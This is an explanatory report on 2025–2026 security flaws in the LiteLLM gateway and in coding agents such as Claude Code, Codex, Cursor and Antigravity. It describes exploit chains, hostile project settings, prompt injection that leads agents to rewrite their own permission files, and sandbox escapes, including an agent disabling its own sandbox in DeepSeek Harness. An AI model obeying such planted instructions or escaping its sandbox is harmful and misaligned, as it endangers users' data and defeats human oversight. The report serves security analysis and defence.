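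STAR Labs suggests several reasons for the fast patching. BerriAI had rebuilt its release system after attackers planted malicious LiteLLM packages in March, it seemed to be strengthening the product before Pwn2Own, and other researchers were reporting bugs. Those reports probably explain a lot of the patching. Obsidian says BerriAI merged the fix for the role flaw on 10 April, nine days before releasing the version that STAR Labs exploited, which didn't yet include the fix. STAR Labs was keeping its bugs for the contest, so BerriAI wasn't reacting to its work.

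Patching looked much slower to those who reported the bugs. Obsidian emailed BerriAI on 19 February. A first fix for guardrails followed within five days, but the fix for the role flaw took seven weeks to write and longer to reach a stable release. In early April Obsidian was still trying to confirm that BerriAI had received its report. X41 also reported the guardrail flaw in February, and published it on 8 April without a patch because the agreed embargo had expired.

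Customers had little warning of some fixes. flex0geek independently found the same role flaw and used it in a chain that worked 120 times in a row. He later saw that BerriAI had fixed the flaw, but he could find no public notice of the fix. NVD's *CVE-2026-47102* (2026), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, shows that the CVE record arrived on 21 May. Anyone comparing versions of the public code could have spotted the flaw almost six weeks earlier, but a company that waited for a CVE before upgrading would not have known the upgrade was urgent.

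After the contest, the team discovered that ZDI had used a patch release of 1.83.14 that lacked the fix for the master key leak, though BerriAI had added the fix to LiteLLM's code. A separate change had made it harder to register an MCP server, but the team got round this by logging in to the web interface with the stolen master key. Dholakia and Jaffer say in *May Townhall Updates* that version 1.84.1 combined four weeks of security fixes. Companies that install only stable releases can evidently wait some time for a fix that attackers can already read.

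STAR Labs believes it would have won with this exploit, which is plausible but uncertain. The team finished the exploit only after the contest, and the conditions that flex0geek quotes list MCP as out of scope, so ZDI might have rejected the last step. The team could perhaps have used a template flaw instead. flex0geek reports that BerriAI had fixed the template flaw in only one of four places, and that another researcher had combined a leak of environment variables with a template flaw in the same version. But if another contestant had used the same leak, STAR Labs' entry would have been a collision.

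### How the team used Claude

STAR Labs used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from the beginning. The team first asked the model to scan the code for ways around authentication, and one result was the database error that made the caller an admin. They then asked for a way to overload the database, which the model found within a few minutes. Next, the team asked for flaws that would let an admin run code.

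Later the team had the model examine BerriAI's patches, which led it to the metadata trick that the new check on route permissions had missed. Patches are a good place to look because they show which code was recently wrong, and a programmer in a hurry may fix the reported case without looking for similar ones. The model also listed routes, explained unfamiliar code and traced what happened to user-supplied text.

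The team says that people joined the bugs together. They started from the internal user's key and the known ways of running code, worked out what was missing in between, and searched for it. STAR Labs concludes that turning scattered bugs into a reliable exploit still requires human reasoning.

This account is useful evidence of how one experienced team worked with one model in spring 2026, but weak evidence of what models can't do. The team doesn't describe trying to have the model build a complete chain alone, or report how many false leads the model produced. The team's division of labour may reflect habit as much as the model's limits. XBOW's three-bug attack on Chrome, built with AI assistance later that year, suggests that models could soon help with more than finding individual bugs.

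flex0geek gives an example of a false lead. He drafted a report saying that BerriAI didn't sign its container images, then checked the documentation and found that it did. After this he built an AI agent whose only job was to challenge his findings before he submitted them.

### Lessons for the design of gateways

Most of the flaws in the four chains were missing checks that a reviewer might have rated as minor because another check seemed to cover the same danger. No chain depended on a single spectacular bug. According to Obsidian, each layer was built on the assumption that an earlier one had already checked. In version 1.83.7, for example, the update function relied on the route check to keep ordinary users out, but the route check relied on a list that ordinary users could write to.

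STAR Labs argues that LiteLLM should have checked the environment references when it saved them. This is a good argument, because once a dangerous value is in the database, any later feature that reads it can become a way to exploit it. But checking values when they are saved only helps if the check covers every way of saving them. Obsidian found that several functions that create or change keys lacked the same check on route permissions, and BerriAI needed three separate code changes to finish the fix. It would be safer to make all such changes go through one function.

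Looking up secrets in one place would have done even more to protect the master key. LiteLLM replaced references with real secrets in many parts of its code, and each part had to distinguish references written by administrators from those written by ordinary users. A single function could refuse all references from ordinary users. It would also protect against dangerous references saved before the new check existed.

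The guardrail flaws are good evidence against sandboxes that depend on a list of forbidden words. Python offers many ways to reach the same function, and the list has to cover all of them. Jinja2's restricted mode, a sandbox maintained by specialists, did better. After BerriAI turned it on, flex0geek tried about 100 ways to escape it, and all of them failed, but it protected only the places where BerriAI had remembered to use it.

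These lessons are old ones in web security, and applying them would probably improve most gateways. STAR Labs picked LiteLLM because anyone could read the source code and because it expected to find a lot of bugs in a large Python program with many features. Its findings are therefore weak evidence of how common the same flaws are in smaller gateways or ones whose code is secret. They also don't show how many bugs remain in LiteLLM, because the team was looking only for ways to run code under the contest's conditions.

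### The winning entries and later flaws

Much less is public about the successful entries. According to Zero Day Initiative (2026), the contestant k3vg3n scored the only full win against LiteLLM in Berlin by combining three bugs, including SSRF and code injection.

One later CVE, CVE-2026-136535, may come from a contest. It is a flaw in how LiteLLM handles the settings of local MCP servers, and an attacker with an account could use it to run commands. The CVE record, which Torres (2026) reproduces in *LiteLLM LiteLLM*, includes a ZDI case number, so the report went through ZDI, but ZDI also buys bugs outside its contests. A company that tracks attacks listed the flaw as exploited on 26 November.

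Some of the flaws disclosed since the spring repeat earlier mistakes. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes how researchers at the cloud security company Wiz used Claude Code to study LiteLLM and found that its MCP feature accepted any invented access token. If a token failed the check, LiteLLM treated it as possibly belonging to an outside service such as GitHub, and let the request in with an empty identity. As with the database errors in version 1.82.3, a failed check did not stop the request. The possible damage depended on which tools a company had made available to all users.

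Shriki also reports another way for admins to run code through guardrails. Anyone could be an admin on 9.6% of the 3,074 public LiteLLM servers that Wiz examined, because those servers either accepted a default master key or required no login. BerriAI has not blocked one technique because it doesn't consider it a vulnerability. With this technique, an admin can make the gateway forward requests to any address, including the one from which a cloud server obtains its credentials.

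Another flaw could make the gateway check permissions for one route and then serve a different one. LiteLLM determined the route partly from the Host header, which names the site a web request is meant for and which the sender can set to anything. LiteLLM's developers say that only certain configurations were vulnerable and that they fixed the flaw in version 1.84.0. Earlier, in version 1.83.7, they fixed an SQL injection flaw in the code that checks virtual keys, which an attacker could exploit without a valid key.

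In October, *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool* (Palmer, 2026) reported two flaws found by the security company Check Point. One was a missing admin check that let any user change the gateway's configuration and run code. *Security Update* (Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026) had already listed that flaw as fixed in version 1.83.0. The other was an SSRF that could expose the keys for model providers. Palmer says both flaws affected only versions before 1.83.9, so k3vg3n, who attacked a later version, must have used a different SSRF or found a gap in the fix.

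The most severe recent flaw, CVE-2026-145672, let someone without an account read files on the gateway. OffSeq's *Threat Radar* (2026), an online catalogue of vulnerabilities, lists it with a publication date of 6 December and the maximum severity score of 10. BerriAI had released fixes for four lines of the product, and OffSeq knew of no attacks when the record appeared.

In the spring, at least three teams found the role flaw, and three teams found ways out of the guardrail sandbox. This overlap, like the collisions in Berlin, was a poor guide to how many bugs remained, because researchers who looked elsewhere kept finding serious flaws for the rest of the year.

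BerriAI has since begun sending fixes for the most severe flaws to a private registry first, so that companies can install them before the public code reveals the problem. STAR Labs used patches to find new bugs, which supports this reasoning. But anyone who relies on the public version remains vulnerable for longer, without knowing that a fix exists.

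## Coding agents that open a hostile project

To attack LiteLLM, the researchers needed a key or at least a network connection to the gateway. Someone attacking a coding agent can instead publish a project and wait for a developer to open it. Developers often open other people's projects to try out a library, review a colleague's changes or take a coding test for a job. Most know that running a stranger's program is dangerous, but fewer expect anything to run when they only open the folder.

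### What starts when a folder opens

A coding agent looks for a settings file in the project folder before its user types a request. Teams use this file to give everyone on a project the same setup. Claude Code and Codex each read such a file from a hidden folder inside the project. Anyone who can change the project can change the file, and every copy of the project includes it.

Some of these settings name programs for the agent to start, such as an MCP server that searches the team's database or a tool that tidies the code after every edit.

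The agent also runs git, the program that records a project's history, to find out which files have changed and which branch, or parallel version of the project, the user is on. Git has its own settings file in another hidden folder, and several of its settings also name programs. Git starts these programs when it needs them, whether a person or an agent ran git.

The harness takes these steps without the model, so protections built around the model's tool calls may not apply. For example, a git command that the Codex application issues for its own purposes runs outside Codex's sandbox.

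Code editors had this problem before coding agents did. Since 2021, Microsoft's Visual Studio Code has asked users whether they trust a folder, and it disables some features until they say yes. Claude Code asks a similar question when a user starts it in a new folder. The question protects users only if nothing dangerous happens before they answer and they can tell what a yes will allow.

### Claude Code's project settings

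Both conditions failed in Claude Code in 2025. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes three flaws that the security company Check Point found.

The researchers began with hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set moments, such as after an edit. They added a hook to a project's settings file to open Calculator at the start of a session. When they started Claude Code, the trust question included a notice that Claude Code might execute files "with your permission". They answered yes, and Calculator opened at once.

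Claude Code asked for confirmation before the model ran a shell command, so a user could easily have taken "with your permission" to mean that it would ask again before running hooks. Anthropic's fix was a clearer warning for projects that come with such settings.

The new warning mentioned that commands in the project's MCP file might run, so the researchers looked for a way to run one before the user answered. Claude Code had two settings for approving MCP servers in advance, and it accepted them from the project's own settings file, so a project could approve its own servers. The researchers used this to open Calculator while the trust question was still on screen. Anthropic changed Claude Code so that no MCP server starts before the user approves, whatever the project's settings contain.

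The third flaw leaked the user's API key, which works like a password for Anthropic's service, without running any program. A project could set the address to which Claude Code sends its requests to the model. Claude Code sent several requests, each containing the key, before the user had answered the trust question, so an attacker could set the address to their own server and receive the key.

A stolen key could expose more than one person's work, because keys belong to a workspace where a team can share stored files. Anthropic's service did not let users download files they had uploaded, but the researchers got round this by asking Claude to copy them. The service treated each copy as a new file and allowed the download. The researchers could also delete the team's files or run up its bill.

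Anthropic fixed this flaw by holding back all requests until the user has answered. Donenfeld and Vanunu say the fix changed when Claude Code uses the project's address, but don't mention any new limit on which address a project may choose. A user who trusts a hostile project may therefore still be at risk.

These attacks would work through an ordinary project download or a pull request, a proposed change that maintainers review before accepting. Donenfeld and Vanunu point out that reviewers tend to treat settings files as background information and read them less carefully than code.

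Other researchers have kept finding similar weak points. The security vendor Phoenix Security studied leaked Claude Code source and reported three places where version 2.1.87 passed outside text to a command shell, including the code that runs a helper program to fetch credentials. At least one of the three is less alarming than the flaws Check Point demonstrated, because an attacker would first need a way to set an environment variable.

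### The same mistakes in Codex

Check Point had also tested whether the command-line version of Codex handled project settings safely, and found that it didn't (Mill and Vanunu, 2025, *CVE-2025-61260*). According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-61260* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, Codex loaded two settings files from the project without asking for confirmation. An attacker could use them to define an MCP server, and as soon as the user started Codex in that folder, it would run the attacker's command.

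SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI fixed the flaw in version 0.23.0, although INCIBE lists that version as vulnerable. Automated build machines have nobody present to read a trust question, and SecurityWeek quoted a warning that if one of them runs Codex on a project, an attacker could tamper with the software it produces and so reach everyone who installs it.

In January 2026 the security company Mindgard published three more findings about Codex's project settings file. *OpenAI Codex CLI Notify Field Configuration Remote Code Execution* (2026) concerns a setting that names a program for showing notifications. A hostile project could put any command there, and Codex would run it the first time the agent finished a turn. *OpenAI Codex CLI MCP Configuration Remote Code Execution* (2026) covers MCP servers again. *OpenAI Codex CLI Model Provider Configuration Remote Code Execution* (2026) describes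 how a project could redirect Codex's requests to an attacker's server, much as Check Point had done with Claude Code.

Anthropic and OpenAI built their products separately but made the same mistakes, probably because both wanted the convenience of letting a project configure the agent for everyone who works on it. Each setting is harmless when a colleague writes it, but the agent can't distinguish a colleague's file from a stranger's. New features also add more of these settings.

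Mindgard's wider audit suggests that most makers have the problem. Mindgard's Piotr Ryciak presented the results at a conference in March 2026, according to *37 Vulnerabilities Exposed Across 15 AI IDEs*, a post on the developer site DEV Community. He said the company had found 37 flaws in more than 15 coding tools, including Cursor, and that all of them let an attacker run code. This total doesn't separate flaws in project settings from attacks that begin by manipulating the model. Cymulate, another security company, reported prompt injection and binary hijacking in a group of tools that included Cursor's command-line version and the Codex desktop application. In binary hijacking, the attacker gets a tool to start the attacker's program instead of the one it was looking for.

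### Git's settings and the Berlin entries

On 10 September 2026 ZDI published three advisories on Codex bugs from Pwn2Own, presumably the bugs behind the three full wins in Berlin. Two of the bugs involve git's settings file. ZDI's summaries are only a few sentences long, but OpenAI's CVE entries give more detail.

Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting* (2026, ZDI-26-648) credits Sina Kheirkhah of Summoning Team and attributes the flaw to settings that Codex failed to sanitise. OpenAI's description, reproduced in OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19590* (2026), traces the flaw to the project's git setting for the folder that contains hooks, which are programs that git runs at moments such as just before it saves a change. The Codex desktop application ran git automatically and trusted that setting, so a hostile project could direct git to a folder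 of the attacker's programs. Those programs ran outside the sandbox and without the user's approval.

Satoki Tsuji of Ikotas Labs found a flaw that required even less, according to a second Zero Day Initiative (2026) advisory with the same title. The desktop application checked a project's git status as soon as the user opened the project. Git can pass files through a filter, a program that converts their contents, and the project's settings can specify which program to use. According to OpenAI's account in OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19593* (2026), opening the folder was enough to run the attacker's program "without a workspace-trust prompt, command approval, or interaction with a model".

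OpenAI disclosed a closely related flaw at the same time. Git can call a helper program to track which files have changed, and Codex left this feature on when it collected information about a project, according to *CVE-2026-19592* (2026) from CERT.hr, Croatia's national computer emergency team. The flaw affected the command-line version as well as the desktop application. It isn't clear whether it also came from the contest.

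The hook, the filter and the file-monitoring helper are separate git features, and Codex had to guard against each one. Like LiteLLM's list of forbidden words, this approach depends on the programmers knowing every dangerous setting, including any that future versions of git add. Running these automatic checks in the sandbox would be safer, because an overlooked setting would do less damage there.

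All three attacks require the attacker to deliver the whole project folder, for example as a compressed archive. Cloning, the usual way to download a project, isn't enough because git copies the files and their history but not the original's git settings. Developers do receive projects as whole folders, but much less often than they clone them. An attacker could exploit the Claude Code flaws through a cloned project, because Claude Code's settings file is an ordinary project file that git copies.

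The hook and filter flaws need the same delivery and the same action from the user, and both give the attacker the user's full privileges. Yet the hook flaw has a severity score of 7.3 out of 10 and the filter flaw 9.8. The higher score is based on an attack that works over a network and needs no action from the user, although ZDI states that the user must open a malicious folder. A company that used the scores to decide what to fix first would treat two very similar flaws quite differently.

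### A command that Codex misread

The remaining Berlin advisory, ZDI-26-649, is Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex Improper Neutralization of Control Sequences Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026). It credits five people from Compass Security and attributes the flaw to how Codex read the arguments of git commands, which are the words after a command's name that tell it what to do. Certain arguments can make a git command that normally displays information write a file.

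Codex checks what a command will do and, if it classifies the command as safe, runs it without asking the user. MITRE's *CVE-2026-19591* (2026) describes a flaw in this check for PowerShell, the command shell that comes with Windows. PowerShell has a marker that stops it from interpreting the rest of a line in the usual way. Codex parsed the marker differently, so it approved one command while PowerShell ran another.

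For the attack to work, the model had to follow instructions in the hostile project and request the misleading git command. Codex then ran the command without a permission prompt, and git changed Codex's configuration. When Codex next loaded that configuration, it started an MCP server that the attacker had chosen.

Unlike the other flaws, this one involves the model, so the attack could fail if the model ignored the instructions. ZDI's summary leaves this out and mentions only that the victim must open a malicious folder. The attack could also fail on macOS and Linux, where the default sandbox can stop git from writing to the configuration and PowerShell is optional. The MITRE record doesn't list the project arriving with its git settings intact as a requirement, so an ordinary clone should be enough.

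The misreading was still an ordinary bug. Any program that checks a command before passing it to a shell has to interpret it exactly as the shell will, and shells have accumulated odd features over decades. At the Irish contest in October, Ikotas Labs attacked Codex by inserting an extra argument into a command, which suggests that OpenAI had not yet found all of these mistakes.

### Branch names that became commands

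Outsiders can also choose some of the names in a project, and BeyondTrust, which sells tools for managing access, used one of these names to attack the cloud version of Codex. In this version, the user picks a project and branch on GitHub, and Codex works in a container on OpenAI's machines.

SC Media's *OpenAI fixes Codex flaw that could lead to GitHub token theft* describes a flaw in how Codex set up its container, before the model began work. Codex put the branch name, unchecked, into the shell command that cloned the project, so the shell would run any commands hidden in the name. At that point the container also held the access token that lets Codex act for the user on GitHub, and the attacker's commands could read the token and send it away.

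SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Allowed GitHub Token Compromise* reports that BeyondTrust automated the theft, so an attacker could use the short-lived token before it expired. The researchers could also steal tokens from several users of the same project, so someone with permission to create a branch there might gain access to the other users' private code. A second version of the attack worked when someone mentioned Codex in a comment to request a code review.

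Users had little chance of noticing, because the researchers disguised the branch name so that Codex's interface displayed only its harmless beginning, "main", the usual name for a project's principal branch. They could also make the hostile branch the default, so that users would select it without thinking. OpenAI rated the flaw critical and finished fixing it in January 2026.

### Plugins and the pinned version

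Plugin4Shell, the most widely reported flaw of this kind, affected Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. AIR Security researchers Or Nevo, Dor Granat and Niv Hoffman published it on 17 September 2026. The hostile material was in the repository of a plugin, an add-on for the agent, so the attack could work even if the user's own project was safe.

Agents install plugins from online marketplaces. To stop a plugin's owner from replacing reviewed code with something harmful, the marketplace records a commit hash, a 40-character fingerprint that git calculates from one version of the code. The agent is supposed to install only that version.

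Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, explains that git lets people give a branch the same name as a commit hash, the fingerprint that identifies a specific version of the code. If a name could mean either, git used the branch. The plugin's owner could therefore name a branch after the reviewed version's hash and put different code in it. The agent requested the reviewed version, received the attacker's, and reported that it had installed the right one. Gemini CLI fetched the correct version at first, but a specially named branch could replace it at the next step.

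A fingerprint is useful because it is hard to produce different code that matches it, but the agents never compared the fingerprint with the code git delivered. The fix is one line of code that compares them and stops if they don't match.

AIR Security calls the attack "zero-click", which is true only for someone who already has the plugin. Sakis (2026) notes in *Plugin4Shell* that the attack needs no action from the user when automatic updates are on. The attacker also has to own the plugin's repository or break into it, so they can attack the plugin's existing users but can't target just any developer.

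Anthropic and OpenAI had released fixes by the time Constantin wrote on 21 September. Microsoft had not fixed Copilot, and Google did not plan to fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (October 2026) stresses that the plugin still appeared to be pinned to the reviewed version, so a user who checked would have found nothing wrong.

### Who is responsible

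There is a reasonable argument that users should bear some of this risk, since they accept the consequences when they read a warning and trust the folder. A developer who downloads a project usually means to run it eventually, and building it may run its author's code anyway. An agent that ignored all project settings would be less useful to teams, and one that asked about each setting separately would add to the approval fatigue that Anthropic already worries about.

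Researchers reply that users can't judge what they are accepting. Trend Micro made the same point after the Berlin contest. It traces the weaknesses in Codex, Claude Code and Cursor to misplaced trust between agents and users, and to common developer tools gaining powers that are dangerous when an agent uses them.

The published cases make it possible to check what users had agreed to when each attack took effect.

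| Case | When the attack took effect | What the user had agreed to |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, hooks | After the trust question | Trusting the folder, after wording that suggested further questions |
| Claude Code, MCP servers | Before the user answered | Nothing |
| Claude Code, request address | Before the user answered | Nothing |
| Codex, git filter | On opening the folder | Nothing beyond opening it |
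| Codex, git hooks (ZDI-26-648) | When Codex ran git automatically | Opening the project, but not the hook |
| Codex, PowerShell (ZDI-26-649) | After the model followed the project's instructions | Opening the project, but not the command |
| Codex, branch name | During container setup | Work on a branch whose full name the interface hid |
| Plugin4Shell | On installing or updating the plugin | A different version of the plugin |

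The consent argument fits only the first of these attacks reasonably well, and even there the wording was misleading. In the others, the agent acted before asking, never asked, or delivered something different from what the user had approved. Better-informed users would not have prevented most of these attacks, so the vendors were responsible for those.

Anthropic and OpenAI seem to agree, since they fixed the flaws in their own products and published CVE records for most of them. But these cases are a biased sample, because a flaw is more likely to get an official record if the vendor accepts it as one, and a report that the vendor rejects may never become public.

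In February 2026 Zero Day Initiative (ZDI, 2026) told OpenAI about another Codex flaw that involved a malicious repository. OpenAI reproduced the behaviour in April, then rejected the report a week later as outside the scope of its reward programme. ZDI replied that it didn't want a reward and asked when a fix would arrive. OpenAI answered that the flaw was not in Codex's default product surface, and ZDI announced that it would publish the flaw as a zero-day. ZDI's only advice to users was to restrict their use of the product. OpenAI was arguing about which features it has to defend rather than about consent, but both arguments leave the user with the risk.

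The harder case is a user who accepts a clear warning and then runs a hostile hook. Anthropic's position is much stronger here because of its improved warning, but the user still has to decide about a whole folder at once, often before looking inside it. Donenfeld and Vanunu sensibly advise developers to inspect the hidden settings folders first, but many would do that by opening the project in an editor, which has settings files of its own.

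Trend Micro's point about misplaced trust is therefore correct, but it explains only part of the problem. It fits the Claude Code hooks well, because Anthropic relied on users to understand a vague warning. In the Codex git flaws, users never faced a decision, because OpenAI's software treated the project's settings as safe and git followed them. Trend Micro's other cause, tools with too much power, explains the Codex flaws better.

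Vendors could make the user's decision easier by letting a project request extra powers but never grant them to itself. Anthropic's fix for MCP servers works this way.

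## Hostile text, tool calls and sandbox escapes in coding agents

In most attacks that rely on a developer opening a project, the attacker puts a dangerous settings file in the folder beforehand. But coding agents can also write settings files, so an attacker who can only supply text that the model reads, such as a bug report or a chat message, may be able to get the agent to write the file.

Such an attack begins when the agent reads the attacker's text during normal work. The model follows the instructions in the text and makes a tool call that the harness permits, usually to create or edit a file inside the project. A program with more privileges than the agent, such as the code editor it runs in, later reads that file and runs whatever it specifies. Nearly all the fixes in these cases changed ordinary software rather than the model.

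### Agents that changed their own settings

In the summer of 2025, the agent in Microsoft's GitHub Copilot could create and edit project files without asking, and it saved each edit to disk before the user could review it. It could also edit the project's Visual Studio Code settings file, where an experimental setting could turn off every permission prompt.

Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, a post on a security blog, shows how a comment in a source file could exploit this. The comment told the agent to turn on the setting, which took effect immediately, and then to run a command. The attack worked on Windows, macOS and Linux. A version that hid the instructions in invisible characters worked several times but was unreliable, and models often refused it.

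The model should not have obeyed a comment, and Copilot should not have let the agent edit the file that controlled the agent's own permissions. Microsoft was already tracking the problem when the blog reported it on 29 June, and released a fix in August. The post doesn't describe what the fix changed. The fix seems to have been incomplete, because a researcher's message from November, quoted on Intruder's *CVE-2025-53773* page, announces a way around it and a further fix from Microsoft.

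Cursor had a similar flaw that summer. It kept a list of MCP servers in a settings file and started any new server as soon as its entry was saved. *When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells* (Abu, 2025) describes an attack that began with a message in a public Slack channel. The user had connected Cursor to Slack, so the agent fetched the message, which led the model to "improve" the list by adding the attacker's entry. Cursor presented the edit as a suggestion but had already saved it, so the attacker's program ran even if the user rejected the edit.

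GCVE's *CVE-2025-54135* (2025) attributes the flaw to Cursor's approval rule. Cursor required approval to edit a hidden settings file but not to create one, so a project without an MCP file was vulnerable. Cursor's developers merged a fix one day after receiving the report. Abu gives the fixed version as 1.3, while GCVE gives 1.3.9.

Cursor's advisory, quoted by SecurityWeek, correctly says an attacker would have to combine the flaw with "a separate prompt injection vulnerability". But any agent that reads messages from strangers is exposed to prompt injection, so the attack was easier than this suggests. Official ratings also differ on how difficult it was. In the score published with the record, 8.6 out of 10, the attack is rated as complex, while the US vulnerability database rates it as simple and gives 9.8.

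### A sandbox boundary chosen by the model

Codex and Cursor control shell commands with a sandbox that usually lets a command write only inside the project folder.

When the model in Codex requests a command, it can specify the folder in which the command should run. The security company Miggo explains that in versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0, Codex ran the command in that folder and also told the sandbox to allow writing there. A model could therefore get permission to write in a folder by asking to work in it. This could happen without an attacker, since a model that picked the wrong folder by mistake would also have gained write access to it.

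According to OSV's *CVE-2025-59532* (2025), OpenAI fixed the flaw in version 0.39.0, which sets the sandbox boundary from the folder where the user started the session, regardless of what the model specifies. The flaw did not affect the sandbox's separate block on network access.

Cursor made almost the same mistake. Debian's *CVE-2026-50548* explains that Cursor's sandbox granted write access to a command's working folder, which the agent could choose. An attacker could use this to overwrite the helper program that applied the sandbox, so that later commands would run outside it. The user only had to type a harmless request that led the agent to the attacker's text.

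*DuneSlide* (Ravia, 2026) reported this flaw and another Cursor sandbox escape, both with a severity score of 9.8. Cursor 3.0 fixed them on 2 April 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Critical Cursor Flaws Could Let Prompt Injection Escape Sandbox and Run Commands* (2026). OpenAI's version of the mistake had been public for six months by then. Vendors could find many of their own bugs by checking their code against competitors' advisories.

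### Files that other programs run later

Even a sandbox with the right boundary may not contain the agent, because the project folder contains many files that other programs run. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) collected seven findings by the security company Pillar in Cursor, Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity, a Google code editor with a built-in agent. In almost every case, the agent stayed within its sandbox and wrote something that a program outside it later ran or trusted. Pillar sells software that monitors these handovers, so it benefits if they seem alarming, but the vendors confirmed most of the findings.

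Cursor, for example, accepted hook settings written for Claude Code. *The hook was already in the workspace* (Cohen, 2026) describes a test in which a sandboxed agent wrote one of these settings files. When the agent finished its turn, Cursor ran the hook outside the sandbox without asking. A malicious project could also already contain the hook, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-48124*. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 3.0.0. Cohen suggests that vendors tend to protect their own settings folder and overlook the ones they support for compatibility.

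Git's settings gave agents another way out of Cursor's sandbox. Cursor 2.5 fixed a flaw that let an agent write git hooks, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-26268* (2026). Cursor also blocked the agent from writing to git's settings file, but only at the file's usual location, and git lets a project keep its settings in a folder with a different name. In *Git directories do not have to be called .git*, Cohen (2026) had the agent create a repository with such a folder. Cursor's git extension detected the repository and ran git on it outside the sandbox, and git started the program specified in the settings. Cursor closed this route in version 3.0.0 too.

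Python projects often contain a virtual environment, a folder with the project's own copy of Python. An extension that comes with Cursor finds these copies and runs each one to check its version. The agent, inside the sandbox, could replace a copy with a different program, which the extension would then run outside the sandbox. Lisichkin (2026) explains in *The sandbox let me edit a venv, and something else ran it* that protecting the usual folder names would not have been enough, because the extension recognises an environment by its contents. Lisichkin got it to run programs from folders called "data_cache" and "build_output". Cursor has fixed this flaw as well. Lisichkin advised turning off the automatic search or stopping the agent from writing the files that the search looks for.

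Antigravity protected certain files in the project's editor settings folder, but not the file that defines tasks. Visual Studio Code, on which Antigravity is based, can run a task automatically when the user opens a folder. In Lisichkin's *A time bomb in .vscode* (2026), the agent wrote a task and turned on the setting that lets tasks start without asking the user. The task would run only when the user reopened the project, so the planted instructions ended by telling the agent to suggest a restart.

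Adding the missing file to Antigravity's list would stop only this attack. Lisichkin argues that the editor should instead refuse to automatically run settings that an agent wrote. This would address the cause, but the editor would have to record which files the agent had written, and that record could be lost when a colleague downloaded a copy of the project.

In most of Pillar's demonstrations, the researcher typed the instructions directly into the agent. The prompt for the Python attack told the model that the script was a test and should fail. Pillar points out that an attacker could put the same instructions in a project's documentation, but the demonstrations don't show how often a model would follow instructions hidden there.

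### Commands that ran without asking

Most coding agents run some commands without asking the user for approval. Codex had a built-in list of commands that it treated as harmless and ran outside the sandbox without approval.

One of them was a git command that displays a saved change and, with certain options, can also write text of the caller's choice to a file. In Fogel (2026), *GitPwned*, a user asks Codex for help with a list of changes and points it to online documentation that contains planted instructions. Codex follows them and uses the git command to alter the project's git settings. The next time the user compares two versions of a file, git runs the attacker's program. In the same demonstration, Codex asks permission before running a download command, because that command isn't on the list.

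OpenAI fixed the flaw in version 0.95.0 on 4 February 2026, four weeks after the report. Fogel recommended checking the options as well as the command's name, or removing git from the list. Checking options correctly is hard, as Compass Security's attack on Codex in Berlin showed three months later.

Bugcrowd, the company that screens vulnerability reports for OpenAI, at first could not reproduce Fogel's attack because the model refused to follow the planted instructions. Fogel replied that a model might refuse nine times and comply on the tenth, and that nothing in Codex would then stop the attack. OpenAI accepted the report and rated the flaw 8.6.

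Fogel is right that this was a flaw in Codex, since a sandbox is meant for cases where the model does the wrong thing. An attacker can also try many times, by planting text in many places and rewording it. But "nine times" is only an illustration, and the report gives no figure for how often the model refuses. That rate matters a great deal to someone deciding how urgently to update.

Cursor let users list commands that the agent could run automatically. The list did not restrict the shell's built-in commands, which an agent could use to change environment variables and so alter what an approved command did. Docker, the container company, describes the result as one command being approved and something else running. In *The Agent Security Paradox*, danusminimus, the researcher who reported the flaw, writes that Cursor received the report in August 2025, called the flaw a "systemic issue"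 in September and released a fix in January 2026. The fix for the MCP file took one day, which suggests that a flawed design is much harder to repair than a missing check.

Antigravity did not apply its command checks to its file-search tool. The tool passed the search text to a separate program, which could treat specially written text as an instruction to run another program. In *Prompt Injection leads to RCE and Sandbox Escape in Antigravity*, Lisichkin (2026) had the agent create a file and then run it through a search. Secure Mode, Antigravity's strictest setting, did not prevent this because it restricted shell commands, and Antigravity treated the search as a built-in tool. Google fixed the flaw on 28 February 2026, less than eight weeks after Lisichkin reported it.

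Other researchers have found many mistakes of the same kinds. In *Bad Vibes*, a Black Hat Asia talk subtitled "Pwning Coding Agents 70 Times With The Same Bugs", Ashkenazi and Tsukerman (2026) sorted them into command injection, file system flaws and sandbox escapes.

### Services within the agent's reach

A sandbox restricts the agent's own process, but the agent may be able to act through another program. Many developers have Docker Desktop, which runs containers through a background service that can read and write the user's files. Lisichkin (2026), in *One Docker socket to rule them all*, found that sandboxed agents in Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI could connect to this service if the user had turned on network access. The agent could then start a container with access to the user's whole home folder, while the sandbox detected only the agent's writes inside the project.

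Unlike these three sandboxes, which allowed only what the agent needed, Antigravity's allowed everything except a list of forbidden actions. In Lisichkin's *Escaping Antigravity's Allow-Default Seatbelt* (2026), the agent escaped by getting macOS to start a program outside the sandbox. macOS marks files created by a sandboxed program and blocks them from being started this way, but the agent could put its files where macOS couldn't attach the mark. Apple had restricted an earlier form of this trick in 2023, but Antigravity's list didn't cover the steps needed to get around Apple's changes.

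The most direct escape of this kind was in DeepSeek Harness, an open-source coding agent that DeepSeek released in August 2026. A local web interface controlled each session, including whether the sandbox was on. OX Security's *DeepSeek Harness Vulnerability Lets AI Agents Escape Their Own Sandbox* reports that a sandboxed agent could call this interface to turn off both the sandbox and the permission prompts. This took one command and worked on a default installation.

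Several design decisions made this possible. The sandbox restricted where the agent could write files but not its network access, so the agent could reach programs on the same machine. The interface required no password and used a request's Host header, which the sender controls, to check whether the request was local. DeepSeek Harness also gave the agent's shell the interface's address and the session's identifier, according to The Hacker News' *DeepSeek Harness Flaw Let AI Agents Disable Their Own File Sandbox* (2026).

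DeepSeek Harness showed a permission prompt only when a command requested more access than the session already had. This command changed the session's settings without requesting more access, so no prompt appeared, and the log recorded the change as the user's own.

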